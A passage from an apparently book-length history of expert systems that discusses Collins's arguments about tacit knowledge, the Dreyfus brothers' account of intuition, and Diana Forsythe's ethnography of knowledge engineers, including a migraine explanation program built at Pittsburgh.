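In the 1980s Collins and two colleagues, Green and Draper, built CRYSTAL, an expert system to teach people how to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. They wrote it with APES, a set of tools for building expert systems in the programming language Prolog. They described the work in a 1985 paper, *Where's the Expertise?*, and Collins returned to it at length in his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*. In a review of the book, Richard Ennals quotes Collins's reason for building the system, which was that anyone who tries to put knowledge into a computer meets the questions about knowledge "in an acute and well-defined form".

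The project centred on the difference between extracting rules from a craft and learning to practise it. In the most common way of growing semiconductor crystals, for instance, the grower melts the material, touches a small seed crystal to the surface and slowly draws it upwards, so that the melt freezes onto it. A grower can state a temperature, a pulling speed and what to do if the crystal becomes too thick, and a program can store all of this as rules. But whoever follows the rules still has to see when the seed has started to melt, know how clean is clean enough, and tell a good crystal from a spoiled one.

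Collins compared expert knowledge to chicken soup with dumplings. The knowledge engineer pours it through a colander, which catches the dumplings (the facts and rules that the expert can state) and lets the soup drain away. The program gives its user only those facts and rules, so the user has to supply the rest of the knowledge.

Collins later made a detailed study of knowledge that is hard to write down, again using an example involving crystals. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists at Glasgow University tried to repeat a Russian measurement of the "quality factor" of sapphire, a number that expresses how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A team in Moscow had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. The physicists hung a small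 cylinder of sapphire from a thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and timed how fast the vibration died away. Any energy that leaked into the thread or its clamp lowered the measured quality factor.

The Russians had published a book that recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. Its diagram showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken that for a simplified drawing. The Glasgow physicists learned the rest by working beside a member of the Moscow team. They saw that he used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He spent half as long as they did pumping out the air, and saved the best vacuum for final measurements. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some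 people had suitable skin, so their notebook included entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". Above all, they learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted a result. In June 1999, after he had spent another week with them, they measured a value above 100 million.

Collins's own article puts most of this into words, and a program could include rules about short threads and rough vacuums. He also suggested that scientists report how many attempts a measurement had taken, so that others would know how long to persist. The right amount of grease is harder to specify. A physicist at Glasgow judged it by looking at the band the thread left on the crystal, and said there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much". A rule to grease the thread lightly is useful to someone who already has that feel.

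### Why more rules do not help

Collins drew on philosophy to answer engineers who might say that the program just needs another rule, one that says what "lightly" means. He had started from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom he had discovered through Peter Winch's book *The Idea of a Social Science*. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote up the laser study, and that a referee told him it was his subject.

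Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2 each time. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to always add the same amount as before, but the pupil may take "the same" to mean 2 up to 1,000 and 4 from there to 2,000. Each explanation is another rule that the pupil can also misapply.

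Collins's 1974 paper also alludes to a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that plainly follows from them. Achilles persuades it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still declines to draw the conclusion, and asks for a fourth premise to connect it to the first three. The list never ends, because drawing an inference is an ability that adding premises cannot supply.

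Ordinary algebra depends on the same sort of ability. Pupils know that *x* means the same whether it is written in chalk or ballpoint pen, and on any day of the week, but that the *x* in one exercise need not equal the *x* in the next. Collins pointed out that a man may remember the week Mr Jones taught him to solve equations, but it would make no sense for him to say that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week.

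Collins held that a community settles how to apply a rule, because the rule itself cannot. The pupil who writes 1,004 is wrong because people who teach, use and check arithmetic do not continue the series that way. Newcomers learn to continue as they do through socialisation, which means living or working among them. A program that consists of rules has not been socialised and is not a member of the community. When it gives good advice, its users must therefore be supplying what the rules leave out, by interpreting its questions, recognising which cases it suits and correcting answers that make no sense. MYCIN's users did this whenever they decided what counted as an "adequate" dose. The sociologist Brian Bloomfield later used the same regress argument against rule induction.

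*Artificial Experts* illustrates membership with a spy who must pass as a native of Semipalatinsk, then a Soviet city, which he has only studied from a distance. He can memorise its streets and history. But an interrogator who grew up there will sooner or later ask about something any native would know that his teachers never thought of.

Philosophers disagree about what the example of Wittgenstein's pupil shows, and Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans concede that only a minority accept the sociological reading. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and some of his readers think one person's settled practice could provide this without a community.

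Another, simpler objection is that a computer does not interpret its rules. Its circuits add 2 at 1,000 exactly as they do at 10, without needing a further rule, so the regress cannot show that machines are unable to follow procedures. It does show that carrying out a procedure faithfully does not guarantee a result people would accept in a case its authors did not foresee. This weaker claim is enough to explain why an expert system might be brittle.

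### The pocket calculator and other tools for experts

The pocket calculator is a difficult case for Collins because it takes no part in social life, yet seems to be better at arithmetic than the people who taught him what counts as arithmetic. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, repeats the answer he gave in *Artificial Experts*, using his own height as an example. He is 69 inches tall, and an inch is 2.54 centimetres, so the calculator displays 175.26. This is not his height, since a person's height changes by more than a tenth of a millimetre with every breath. He reads the display as 175 without noticing the change. Collins calls this "repair" and compares it to a listener filling in a speaker's mumbled words.

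A programmer could make the calculator round its answers. The usual classroom rule is to keep only as many significant figures as the least precise number in the calculation. Since 69 has two, the rule gives 180 centimetres, nearly 5 too many. Rounding to the nearest centimetre works for people's heights but would ruin a machine part. Collins accepts that programmers can easily make a computer cope with any particular example once somebody has pointed it out, but he claims that somebody will always have to point out new ones.

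Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch explained why a calculator can still multiply well by distinguishing two kinds of action in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). A mimeomorphic action is one that people prefer to carry out with the same behaviour every time, such as multiplying digits or making a standard golf swing. A polimorphic action calls for different behaviour in different social circumstances. Greeting people is an example, because someone who greeted everyone with the same words in the same tone, several times a day, would soon no longer seem to be greeting them. A machine can take over a mimeomorphic action by reproducing the behaviour without understanding it, but it would have to understand the social circumstances to take over a polimorphic one.

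The distinction helps identify which parts of a job to automate first. It is less useful for predicting how far automation can go, because people can reorganise their work to suit a machine. Physicians using MYCIN disliked the order of its questions but could answer them, and doing so turned a varied conversation between colleagues into a fixed routine.

Collins therefore thought expert systems could be useful. According to Ennals, he regarded them as tools for experts, and thought that knowledge nobody can explain caused problems only when builders expected non-experts to use the system. Ennals remarked that companies selling such systems would not welcome this conclusion. But d'Agapeyeff's customers were already using expert systems in a similar way, since many of their programs advised people who worked in the field. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with CRYSTAL's purpose of teaching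 people to grow crystals. Learners do not yet have the knowledge that nobody can explain, so on Collins's account they could learn from the program only with an experienced grower nearby.

### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

For many years Collins used the term "tacit knowledge" for everything that people pass on by working together. He came to think that the term lumped together very different things. In the sapphire paper he listed five kinds, ranging from tricks that scientists deliberately keep to themselves to abilities that perhaps nobody will ever be able to spell out, such as speaking one's native language. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he reduced the list to three.

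Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that a colleague needs to be told, as with the Russian's short threads. Once the need is clear, they can explain it, although perhaps only a piece at a time. D'Agapeyeff's method of letting experts watch a rough program make mistakes was a good way to collect this knowledge.

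Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi had given a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: when the machine starts to tip, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. In full, for a steady turn, the radius is

*v*² / (*g* tan *α*),

where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *α* the angle. A cyclist who is travelling at 5 metres a second and tips by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is about 7 metres. No one can work this out before hitting the ground, but Collins thought a robot with faster reactions might ride by the formula. A person might manage it on the Moon, where a bicycle would fall more slowly.

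Collins located collective tacit knowledge in society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists and when they will give way. Keith Taber, who reviewed the book, reports that Collins described individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge. Collins also gave the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but someone who shares the tastes of the people who will eat the bread has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

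Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from what we now know will not make it explicit, though a genius might explain social life tomorrow.

This scheme weakens the laser study as evidence about machines. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which by his definition someone could have written down. The three kinds feel alike to a person who lacks them, because the person acquires each by spending time with someone who knows. The laboratories' need for personal contact therefore cannot show how much of their knowledge was collective.

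*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes a different criticism, that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. On this view, it is odd to say that a cyclist's skill becomes less tacit because an engineer has built a robot that can ride. This is a fair criticism if Collins's classification is meant to describe what the cyclist knows. But someone building an expert system wants to know whether a machine could do the task by any means, and a classification of tasks may be more useful for that purpose.

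The line between tacit and explicit knowledge can also depend on who draws it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that people have used the uncertain boundary in labour conflicts and to defend their professional independence. He recommends studying how they use it instead of treating tacit knowledge as something that people or groups possess. This caution is useful in knowledge elicitation, where an expert might say a skill can't be described either because that is true or because describing it would help to replace him.

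### The Dreyfus brothers and intuition

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, also thought that rules could not capture expertise, but they located the difficulty in the individual. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor has set. After years of practice, the driver does so without consulting any rule, because the whole situation resembles thousands of earlier ones and calls up the response that worked.

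If the Dreyfuses are right, experts no longer use the rules they learned as beginners. When a knowledge engineer asked for rules, an expert would go back to those, and the program would end up performing like a good beginner. This would explain why MYCIN's physicians had more to say about particular patients than about rules.

To find evidence of intuition, the brothers asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan did not need the kind of deliberate reasoning he was using for the sums. However, one player is a small sample, and Kaplan's brain may have been applying rules too quickly for him to notice, which is roughly what Feigenbaum believed about experts.

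Collins thought the brothers had described people accurately but drawn the wrong conclusion about machines. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they first learned. He attributed this to human bodies, not to the task of typing, since an automatic machine could read clear print and type it as fast as any person. Chess supports him, because a machine can outplay an expert without having the expert's intuition. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

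Collins and Dreyfus also disagreed about how much understanding depends on the body. Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent because they lacked bodies like ours. To recognise a chair, for instance, a creature must be the kind that sits down. Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, countered with Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was almost completely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins and Evans (2015) recount in *Expertise Revisited I* that Collins sided with Lenat about Madeleine. In Collins's view, a community needs bodies that sit to have a concept of chairs, but an individual can pick up the concept from the community's talk. He imagined a lion cub with a gift for conversation that grew up among people, and thought it would learn to speak about chairs as they do "in spite of its funny legs". Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger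 replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this was what mattered.

Collins and Evans do not regard Sacks's account as reliable evidence, because he wrote it for another purpose. They later ran tests in which people tried to pass in conversation as members of a group they did not belong to. They expected blind people to reveal the limits of what talk alone can teach about sight, and were surprised when the tests showed none. These results favour Collins over Dreyfus on whether an individual needs bodily experience. They also commit him to a risky position. If talk is enough for a person, then a machine that could be socialised through language would not need a body, and language models are the obvious machines to test this on.

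The Dreyfuses and Collins predict different failures. If the Dreyfuses are right, a program built from stated rules should fall short of the expert even on routine cases. PUFF's close agreement with a lung specialist is evidence against that, though PUFF was a favourable case. Collins would expect PUFF to work well for lung specialists and their staff, and to have problems when its users lacked their training.

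### BACON and the laws of nature

In 1989 Peter Slezak, an Australian philosopher, argued that computer programs had already proved the sociologists wrong. His main target was the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge, which held that sociologists should explain scientists' beliefs by social causes, whether the beliefs were true or false. Slezak reasoned that, if so, a program that was not part of any society should be unable to discover a scientific law. He pointed to programs that had done so, including BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others had developed from the late 1970s. BACON had found several well-known laws of physics from tables of numbers, including Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year.

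BACON used a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. Three imaginary planets show how this leads to Kepler's law:

| Planet | Distance *D* | Year *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
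| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance and year rise together, so the program divides distance by year. The ratio, *D*/*P*, falls as the distance rises, so the program multiplies those two and obtains *D*²/*P*. This term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them and obtains *D*³/*P*², which is the same for all three planets. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the year.

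Collins replied in the same journal that BACON had depended on a society, because its programmers had given it knowledge that a society had produced. They knew from the history of science which two quantities to put in the table and which measurements to trust, while Kepler had to decide this for himself. The programmers also had to set how far the numbers could vary before BACON stopped treating them as constant.

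Before the Glasgow physicists worked with their Russian colleague, they would get the same value for sapphire several times in a morning and be tempted to accept it. The value was steady because the energy was leaking away in the same way on each run. A program that looked for constants would have accepted it. Collins called a harder version of this problem the "experimenters' regress." It arises when scientists dispute what the right result is. They can tell whether an experiment was done properly only by whether it gave the right result, and they can find out the right result only from a properly done experiment. Astronomers had settled all such questions long before Kepler's figures reached BACON.

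Simon and Yulin Qin tested the remaining step by giving 14 people Kepler's figures without saying what they were. In 1990 they reported that four had found the law. This supports the view that finding the formula is ordinary problem-solving that needs no special genius and that a program can do, but it does not explain where the figures came from.

Collins's argument about BACON is stronger than Slezak's. Slezak needed a discovery made without any contribution from a scientific community, but BACON started from a table that such a community had prepared. Slezak was right, though, about the step the program did take. Once the table is fixed, the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the year regardless of anybody's social interests, and a sociologist who claimed to explain that proportion by social causes would be mistaken. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had worked with Collins,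 identified a related tension in Collins's own work, between the realism behind his idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism behind the experimenters' regress (Pinch 2013). In the laser study, Collins can tell who has acquired the skill by whether their laser works, whereas scientists in the regress have no such independent check.

Collins's reply to Slezak also risks making his own argument impossible to refute, because he could credit every success of a machine to the people who prepared its data or repaired its output. He has tried to avoid this by accepting that a machine would count against his argument if it passed a demanding version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. In Collins's version, the judge would use the broken, context-dependent language that people normally use with one another, and the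 machine would have to do its own share of the repair.

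## Forsythe argued that engineers construct the knowledge they say they extract

Collins explained why nobody can write down everything an expert knows. The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the knowledge engineers who were trying to do so. She argued that the engineers, who described their job as extracting knowledge, helped to construct it by choosing the expert, the questions and the wording of the rules. If she was right, some of the gaps in expert systems came from the engineers' habits, and more careful engineers could have avoided them.

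### An anthropologist among engineers

Forsythe used ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time with a group, takes part in its daily life and compares what its members say with what they do. She began in 1986 at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, where she worked with Bruce Buchanan of the MYCIN project, and continued to observe laboratories for most of the next decade. By the early 1990s both were at the University of Pittsburgh.

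Forsythe was a colleague of the people she studied and wrote papers with some of them. Her father, George Forsythe, had founded Stanford's computer science department, and one of her essays is about doing fieldwork in her parents' profession. It appears in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection that colleagues published after she drowned on a hiking trip in 1997. According to a reader's summary of the book on AcaWiki, anthropologists had traditionally held more power than the people they observed, but in a laboratory they had less and depended on their subjects. Forsythe's closeness to her subjects let her see things that a visiting interviewer would have missed, but she was also writing about people whose cooperation she needed.

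Forsythe's first paper on the subject was meant to help engineers. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) introduced a project called the anthropological study of knowledge elicitation and warned of pitfalls in both interviewing technique and the engineer's conceptual approach to the task. An engineer interviewing the mechanic who diagnoses cars that will not start could make either kind of mistake. Asking her, "You'd check the battery first, wouldn't you?" is poor technique, because the question suggests its own answer, and training can correct it. Asking an open question but treating her answer as a record of what happens in the garage is a conceptual mistake. Better questions will not reveal it, because the mistake is in how the engineer interprets her answer.

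*The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) cites a remark from Forsythe's later writing that people's ideas of how they ought to act, their accounts of how they do act and the behaviour an observer sees can all differ. An interview can supply only the first two.

Some researchers did borrow from social science to improve the interview. In *Structuring Interviews with Experts During Knowledge Elicitation*, Wood and Ford (1993) proposed four phases of questions. The first brings out the important things and concepts in the expert's field. They wanted to keep the interview separate from the programming and to stop engineers from oversimplifying complex ideas. Their method deals with some conceptual faults as well as technical ones, but the engineer still learns about the work from what the expert says.

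### What engineers took knowledge to be

In "Engineering Knowledge" (1993), Forsythe set out the assumptions that she thought lay behind such interviews, and compared them with the views of social scientists. Daniel Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course on the history of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises seven contrasts:

| Question | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
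|---|---|---|
| What is knowledge? | The answer is nearly obvious | It is very hard to define |
| Who has it? | Experts have it and novices lack it | It depends on the situation and the culture |
| How do people reason? | By formal rules, much as the program does | In ways that depend on their society and culture |
| Where is it? | In the expert's mind | Much of it is in the cultural, social and organisational order |
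| Does tacit knowledge matter? | They tend to ignore it | It is crucial, and needs its own methods |
| How can one learn about it? | Interview the expert | Also watch people at work, and compare |
| How widely does it apply? | Universally | Often only locally |

Forsythe found that engineers blamed the bottleneck on face-to-face talk and hoped to replace it with programs that would question the expert. This fit their view that knowledge is a stable thing inside the expert's head. If an interview only extracts that knowledge, the interview must be at fault when it yields little. Forsythe thought that the engineer and the expert worked out what the knowledge would be by talking. A program that asked the questions would still impose somebody's categories on the answers, but the expert's misunderstandings of those categories would be more likely to go unnoticed.

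Two examples from MYCIN show how rules were constructed. In Davis's TEIRESIAS session, the program suggested the condition about entry through the gut, and Victor Yu devised his certainty factors to suit MYCIN's arithmetic. The finished rule did not exist beforehand in a physician's mind in either case. Rules constructed this way can still be true, and need not be the engineers' inventions. An infection may really have entered through the gut, for example. Forsythe argued that the result depended on choices, and that engineers who thought they were only extracting knowledge had no reason to examine those choices.

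One such choice was whom to ask. Roy notes that most systems relied on a single expert, whose knowledge the builders treated as representative of the whole field. Forsythe also pointed out that many knowledge engineers were white, middle-class Western men, and argued that their systems reflected their interests and perspectives. This argument is more convincing for some rules than for others. It is hard to see what a builder's background could add to a rule that identifies bacteria by shape and stain. But MYCIN's rules also depended on whether an earlier treatment had been "adequate", and the builders' idea of normal practice could easily affect the advice in those cases.

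### What engineers left out

Forsythe's other well-known paper of 1993, *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the engineers' accounts of their own jobs. By "work" they meant thinking about problems and writing programs, and mostly not meetings, telephone calls, e-mail, teaching or keeping the computers running. Because these other tasks took up much of the day, an engineer could be busy all day and still feel that he had done no work.

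Forsythe used the term "deletion" for people's tendency to leave parts of their work, especially the social and routine parts, out of their accounts of it. She thought engineers did this with their own work and then with the work of the experts they interviewed. They asked how an expert solved problems but seldom observed what else the expert did.

Suppose an engineer asks a hospital pharmacist how she checks a prescription. She says she compares the dose with the patient's weight and looks for other drugs that might interact with it. The engineer turns this into sound rules. The pharmacist does not mention that she calls the ward whenever a weight looks odd, because one set of scales there still reads in pounds. Neither she nor the engineer thinks of the call as part of checking a prescription. One day a nurse enters 150 for a patient who weighs 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms. The program treats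 the figure as kilograms and approves more than twice the correct dose.

Engineers would say that this program had fallen off the knowledge cliff. The pharmacist could have explained about the scales in one sentence, unlike the kind of knowledge that Collins thought nobody could spell out. An engineer who had spent a morning in the pharmacy might have noticed the call. Forsythe's diagnosis is therefore more hopeful than Collins's, at least for the part of the problem that deletion explains.

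It is less certain how large that part is. Forsythe observed how engineers talked about work, how they spent their days and how they questioned experts, but she did not observe deletion making a system brittle. In her own abstract, she relates the deletions to brittleness and suggests that brittleness "is also the result of nontechnical factors", including the builders' tacit assumptions. A library abstract of the same paper contains the stronger claim that the systems fail in real situations because their knowledge bases represent expert knowledge incompletely.

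Supporting the stronger version would require giving two teams the same task, letting one only interview the expert and the other also watch the expert at work, and then trying both programs on unusual cases. Forsythe's study made no such comparison, and a knowledge base can also be incomplete because the money ran out. D'Agapeyeff's account of commercial practice gives her some support, however, because an engineer in it heard of the "blue widgets" only by chance.

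### A program for people with migraine

At Pittsburgh, Forsythe herself helped to build a program to explain migraine to patients, on a team that included Buchanan, the computer scientist Johanna Moore and the neurologist Gordon Banks. Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995) explain why they built it in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients*. In one study of 21 medical conversations, doctors asked 91 per cent of the 771 questions. In another, doctors spent less than 1 per cent of the talking time on explanations.

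The team started by assuming that patients knew little about their condition and wanted textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the drugs for it. Neurologists agreed, so the team planned a conventional tutoring program.

Fieldworkers then spent 70 hours observing consultations with 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, at seven sites in the Pittsburgh area. They also interviewed four men and eight women with migraine outside the clinic, usually for a little over an hour. Both assumptions were wrong. The patients knew a great deal about migraine, but mainly about how it behaved in their own lives. They most urgently wanted to know whether they had something worse, such as a brain tumour or a stroke, but they tended not to ask their doctors. After that they wanted to know how the attacks fitted in with what they knew of their bodies, how migraine would affect their work or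 driving, and why it had happened to them. The questions that the neurologists had predicted came last. Several people said that although they had survived every attack so far, the pain of a severe one made them fear that it would kill them.

This is the clearest evidence in Forsythe's work that a tacit assumption can misdirect a design. The engineers had checked their assumptions with domain experts, as good practice required, and the experts had confirmed them. But the neurologists' expertise on migraine did not make them experts on what patients wanted to know. Forsythe (1995), in *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System*, concluded more generally that builders had made good progress on programs that could hold a dialogue with users, but much less on finding out what users wanted or needed to be told.

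The finished prototype first took a medical history on screen, where it showed an average of about 50 of its 104 questions. After the consultation, someone at the clinic entered the diagnosis and prescriptions. The program then produced an information sheet for that patient, who could click on highlighted words and choose further questions from a menu. The builders used 166 questions and other requests for information, which the fieldworkers had collected from people with migraine, to help design the menus.

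The team tried the program with data from a real consultation with a 36-year-old woman, whom they called Camphor. The second paragraph of her sheet tells her not to worry about brain tumours or strokes, since her doctor has diagnosed migraine and her physical examination was normal. Because of the fieldwork, every patient received such a passage, including those who would never have dared to ask.

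The first reason offers little to a patient who doubts the diagnosis. The second is weaker than it sounds, since Buchanan and colleagues themselves write that the examination is usually normal in people with headaches and that no laboratory test can tell migraine from several other kinds of headache. One of the program's possible goals was to convince the patient that the diagnosis was migraine, but the paper describes no goal of helping her question it. For most patients the reassurance would have been true and welcome, but it reflected the doctor's point of view.

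Another of the menu questions was "Will I have migraine my whole life?" The program represented this internally as a goal of alleviating the patient's fears, and it had two strategies for a woman who had not reached menopause. The shorter one told her that migraine often improves after menopause, and the longer one added that attacks often become less frequent with age in both sexes. Camphor's sheet had already used the shorter strategy, so when she asked, the program would use the longer one. Both answers are informative, but the builders had treated her question as a fear to be soothed, and a woman deciding whether to change her job might want to know how many people do not improve.

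The builders therefore took the questions from patients and the answers from medicine. They had collected the program's knowledge of migraine by what they called traditional techniques, from their medical expert, textbooks and literature written for patients. They do not mention using what the twelve interviewees had learned from living with migraine. Patients picked their questions from menus, so they could ask only what the program could answer, and they could compare a drug only with another drug in the knowledge base.

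This could happen without anyone deciding to favour doctors. Computers then could not understand freely typed questions, so the team used menus. A neurologist was on the team, so he supplied the medical facts. The project was meant to save physicians' time, so the team left the consultation unchanged and gave the patient a computer afterwards. Each decision was reasonable, but together they meant that when doctors explained too little, the program gave patients more of what doctors knew. In "New Bottles, Old Wine" (1996), Forsythe argued that the program looked neutral but embodied physicians' assumptions and put medical knowledge above patients' knowledge.

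She had co-authored the 1995 paper, which called the design sound. Sixteen people with headaches tried the prototype, three of them as part of a visit to a neurologist, and all sixteen said they liked using the explanation part. Fifteen learned something new, and twelve learned something they would not have asked a doctor about. One said it had "changed my life". But only nine thought the information would help them manage their headaches better, and eight found something in it confusing or inappropriate. Six said their doctor needed to know something about their headaches that the program had not asked about.

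These were volunteers, and nobody compared the program with a good leaflet or a longer talk with a nurse. Their approval is also compatible with Forsythe's criticism, since people who have had few explanations may be grateful for the doctor's view. The case does show that an anthropologist on the team could correct the assumptions that fieldwork happened to test. The project's aims were set before the fieldwork began and were much harder to change.

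### The exchange with James Fleck

The sociologist James Fleck, who had also studied the artificial intelligence community, replied to "Engineering Knowledge" in *Knowing Engineers?*. His title can mean either engineers who know things or getting to know engineers, so it extends Forsythe's question about engineers' knowledge to her own knowledge of engineers. She answered with "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology", where STS stands for science and technology studies. Her title presents the dispute as one about anthropology as well as engineers. The reader who summarised the book for AcaWiki found the exchange especially illuminating and thought it showed Forsythe to be an "unabashedly critical scholar". This reader also suggested that Fleck's remarks about her writing might well have driven her to the work that followed.

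Forsythe's seven contrasts compare engineers and social scientists in different situations, which may be unfair to the engineers and weaken her argument. The engineers were trying to finish a program, while the social scientists' views are the ones they hold when thinking about knowledge for its own sake. An anthropologist marking sixty exam papers also treats knowledge as something a student either has or lacks, but this doesn't show that she has a naive theory of knowledge.

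Engineers also disagreed with one another. MYCIN's builders wrote that knowledge acquisition transforms knowledge as well as transferring it. William Clancey, who had worked with them, rejected the bottleneck metaphor in 1989, four years before "Engineering Knowledge" appeared. Buchanan had co-written a paper on the pitfalls of elicitation. D'Agapeyeff warned his engineers against choosing their expert from head office, which is close to the advice an anthropologist would have given.

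People also describe their field differently depending on who is listening. Vaux (1999), in *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer*, compared descriptions of artificial intelligence and found that its claimed identity and significance changed with the place, context and audience. An engineer who tells an anthropologist that knowledge is a simple matter may be giving a version meant for outsiders. This was less of a problem for Forsythe than for most researchers, because she worked alongside the engineers for years and could see what they did. If they built a system from interviews with one person and never visited that person's workplace, they were treating knowledge as explicit and individual, whatever they might have said about it. Her account is therefore better evidence of the engineers' routines than of their beliefs.

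Auyang (2009), in *Knowledge in science and engineering*, makes a more general objection to arguments of this type. She writes that it is a truism that scientists and engineers make assumptions, since nobody can think without them. For her, the important questions are whether those assumptions are social or technical, and what reasons scientists and engineers give for their judgments. Some parts of Forsythe's case pass this test better than others. The assumption that migraine patients mainly want to hear about physiology was a specific one about people, and observation showed it to be false. Reliance on a single expert is weaker evidence, because it may reflect a small budget as easily as a belief that knowledge is universal.

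### Did the rules make the engineers narrow?

Forsythe attributed the narrowness of expert systems to their engineers' beliefs about knowledge. Roy accepts most of her observations but argues that those beliefs came largely from the programs themselves, a cause he thinks she overlooked. Engineers had to record everything as formal rules, so he finds it unsurprising that they came to think of knowledge as something that fits into a rule.

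In a 1993 article, Randall Davis, the author of TEIRESIAS, and two colleagues described a knowledge representation as a stand-in for the real thing, which means it always omits something. It commits its users to a view of what exists in the world and favours some ways of reasoning over others. It also has to let a computer work efficiently and let people exchange what they know. An engineer who chooses a representation has therefore already decided much of what the expert will be able to contribute. Roy uses the article to show that researchers elsewhere in artificial intelligence had thought about these omissions, even if Forsythe's informants had not.

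MYCIN's difficulties support his argument, because changing anyone's beliefs about knowledge would not have removed them. Its formula could not handle Yu's small clues when one changed the meaning of another, and the final choice of drug was hard to express as rules.

The migraine program is evidence on the other side. Its builders used Loom, a more flexible language that let them define concepts, state facts about drugs and patients, and have the program reason about how its knowledge was organised. The definition of a migraine attack, for example, included typical findings, triggers and a longest recorded duration of three days. Loom could also hold what patients knew. Camphor's history listed heat, relaxation and sleep as things that relieved her headaches. Since the program could store this about one patient, the builders could have stored what a hundred patients had found helpful and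 offered it to the next. The language did not prevent this, but the builders had not planned to treat patients as a source of general knowledge.

Both causes were probably at work. A better representation would have helped Yu, and Camphor would have benefited from a different choice of experts. Roy expected little from either remedy within the existing approach, and considered any system based on extracting and encoding an expert's knowledge "doomed to failure". He thought a truly expert program would need many representations and would probably have to learn as people do, from life experience and specialist training. This view is close to Collins's, although Roy was more optimistic than Forsythe that researchers might one day build such a program.

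### Later studies of laboratories

Some later ethnographic studies of artificial intelligence bear on Forsythe's results. Starting in 2004, the sociologist Steve Hoffman spent three years with two laboratories in the same computer science department at an American university and attended more than 200 meetings. One group built programs that reason by analogy, funded mostly by federal agencies, including military ones. The other worked on finding and processing information and had ties to advertising, entertainment and communications firms. Hoffman (2015) reports in *Thinking science with thinking machines* that each group's idea of "real AI" excluded the other's work.

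Hoffman saw no consensus in the field on what intelligence is. To get on with their work, researchers replaced that question with a smaller one that their colleagues would accept as good enough, such as how to get a program to recognise two slightly different drawings of a wheelbarrow. This resembles the narrowing that Forsythe described, but the researchers Hoffman studied argued openly about where to draw the line. His study does not refute her account of the 1980s, because it came twenty years later and neither laboratory built expert systems. It does show the risk of attributing a single outlook to a whole field from a few laboratories.

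Unexamined assumptions still occur in machine learning, where systems derive their behaviour from data instead of written rules. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build or use such systems. They found that practitioners formed assumptions independently and recorded them only vaguely. Practitioners reflected on their assumptions but also handled them reactively. This picture is less severe than Forsythe's, in which the builders did not notice their assumptions at all. But the study relies on interviews, and Forsythe would have wanted to see whether the same people reflected as much when a deadline was near.

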